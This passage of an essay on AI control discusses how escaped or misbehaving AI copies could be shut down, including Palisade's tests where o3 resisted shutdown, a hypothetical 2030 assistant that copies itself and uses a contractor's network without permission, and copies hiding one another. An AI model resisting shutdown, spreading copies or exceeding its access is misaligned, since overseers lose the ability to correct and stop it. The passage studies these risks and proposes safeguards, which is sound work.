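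Cutting off the electricity also requires knowing where the hardware is. Sixteen H100s and their servers draw perhaps 20 kilowatts, about as much as 16 American homes. A power company could easily disconnect them if it had the address, but it could not identify them from its billing records.

Barnett and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagree less than their emphases suggest. Barnett wants to use the concentration of hardware mainly to prevent the training of dangerous models, not to contain them afterwards. While a model exists only in its developer's data centres, the developer can stop it, and so can a government with authority over those buildings. After copies have spread to small clusters in several countries, no single supplier, account or power line serves them all. The important disagreement is about how much warning defenders would have before copies spread this way.

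### Whether copies count as one agent

Copies might behave like one agent, many separate agents or rivals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of counting them with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant improve his slow internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and hires some cheap open-weight agents. Three months later the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change. The assistant and its 17 copies could count as one culprit or as 18.

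Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals, so that copies form one agent if they act together for a coherent set of aims, wherever their weights are stored. This is hard for an outside observer to establish, because two copies can behave alike while pursuing different aims. Copies also change as each collects its own conversations and notes, and an operator may later update a copy's weights or instructions. Eventually it is unclear whether the copy is still the same agent.

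Whether a model can escape removal by copying itself depends largely on whether it cares who achieves its goal. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Philosophers call such goals indexical because they refer to the person who has them. If a model wants to be the one that helps a user, a copy's success does not achieve that goal. Arbel and colleagues therefore doubt that sending out the weights would always be an escape from the agent's point of view. The original would still be in the data centre, and the copy outside would be a separate agent with the same abilities.

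In Palisade's shutdown tests, OpenAI's o3 resisted less when instructed to let "the machine" shut down than when instructed to let itself be shut down. The model may have distinguished itself from the computer it ran on, or it may only have reacted to the wording. The other models Palisade tested did not show the effect.

How copies respond to defenders would depend on how they regard one another. If they do not care about one another, they have little reason to hide or restore each other, and one might reveal where the others are in return for being left running. If they share the same aims, any one copy may accept shutdown easily because the others will continue its work, but the whole group would be harder to stop. A promise to preserve a model's weights could persuade it to accept shutdown only if it believes a future copy could pursue its goals.

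Defenders might also hope that a captured copy would call off the others, as Guzmán tried to do with his followers. The captured copy might have no authority over the others, but an argument that persuaded it would have a good chance of persuading them too, since they run on the same weights.

Arbel and colleagues suggest a legal arrangement that would not require settling the question. They call it an "A-corp", a company that identified people own and AIs run. It could hold money and computing time, make contracts and answer lawsuits, but it could act only through a secure digital certificate. They expect the AIs in charge to share control only with others that have the same aims, because any other AI might waste or steal the company's resources. Over time, each company would behave like a single agent that courts could deter with fines.

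Arbel and colleagues designed the A-corp to give AIs incentives, but it could also be used to remove them. A court that froze an A-corp's money and computing time would stop every AI that depended on them, whether those AIs counted as one agent or fifty. It would not stop an AI that ran on stolen chips. They accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, and suggest requiring A-corps for access to computing and American markets. An AI outside the system would then find it harder to operate, since it could not openly rent chips or sign contracts.

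### Officials who do not want to use the switch

A point of removal is useless if the people who control it depend on, admire or underestimate the target. Hitler's judges admired him, and Heinrich Held underestimated Hitler when he lifted the ban on the Nazi party. OpenAI's staff traced the June alert to the right test and let the test continue.

*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* treats OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 as a warning. The board had the legal power to remove him and used it, but pressure from others made it take him back within days. The essay similarly predicts that nobody in control of a misbehaving AI will want to shut it down, that doing so will anger everyone around them, and that they will delay the decision for as long as they can.

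Altman's employees threatened to resign for him. An AI model would have no such employees, but its customers' reliance on it might protect it even more. Keeping Hitler in Landsberg would not have required Bavaria to close any hospitals or banks. If hospitals and banks come to rely on a model, shutting it down will do visible harm the same day, while the harm the shutdown prevents may never become visible. Barnett expects this dependence to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and people's private lives, where some will treat it as a companion. He also expects AI companies to lobby against restrictions, perhaps aided by their own models' persuasive abilities.

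Officials who depend on a model will also find it easier to believe that the danger is small. They may be right, since most alerts are false. An unnecessary shutdown also does harm, so it is important to find ways to reduce that harm before an emergency. Barnett wants any limits on AI development to let existing safe models keep running, partly because people would then lose less. Governments could also require essential services to keep a second model ready, from a different developer and in a different data centre. A hospital that could switch to another model within an hour would have much less reason to resist the shutdown of the first.
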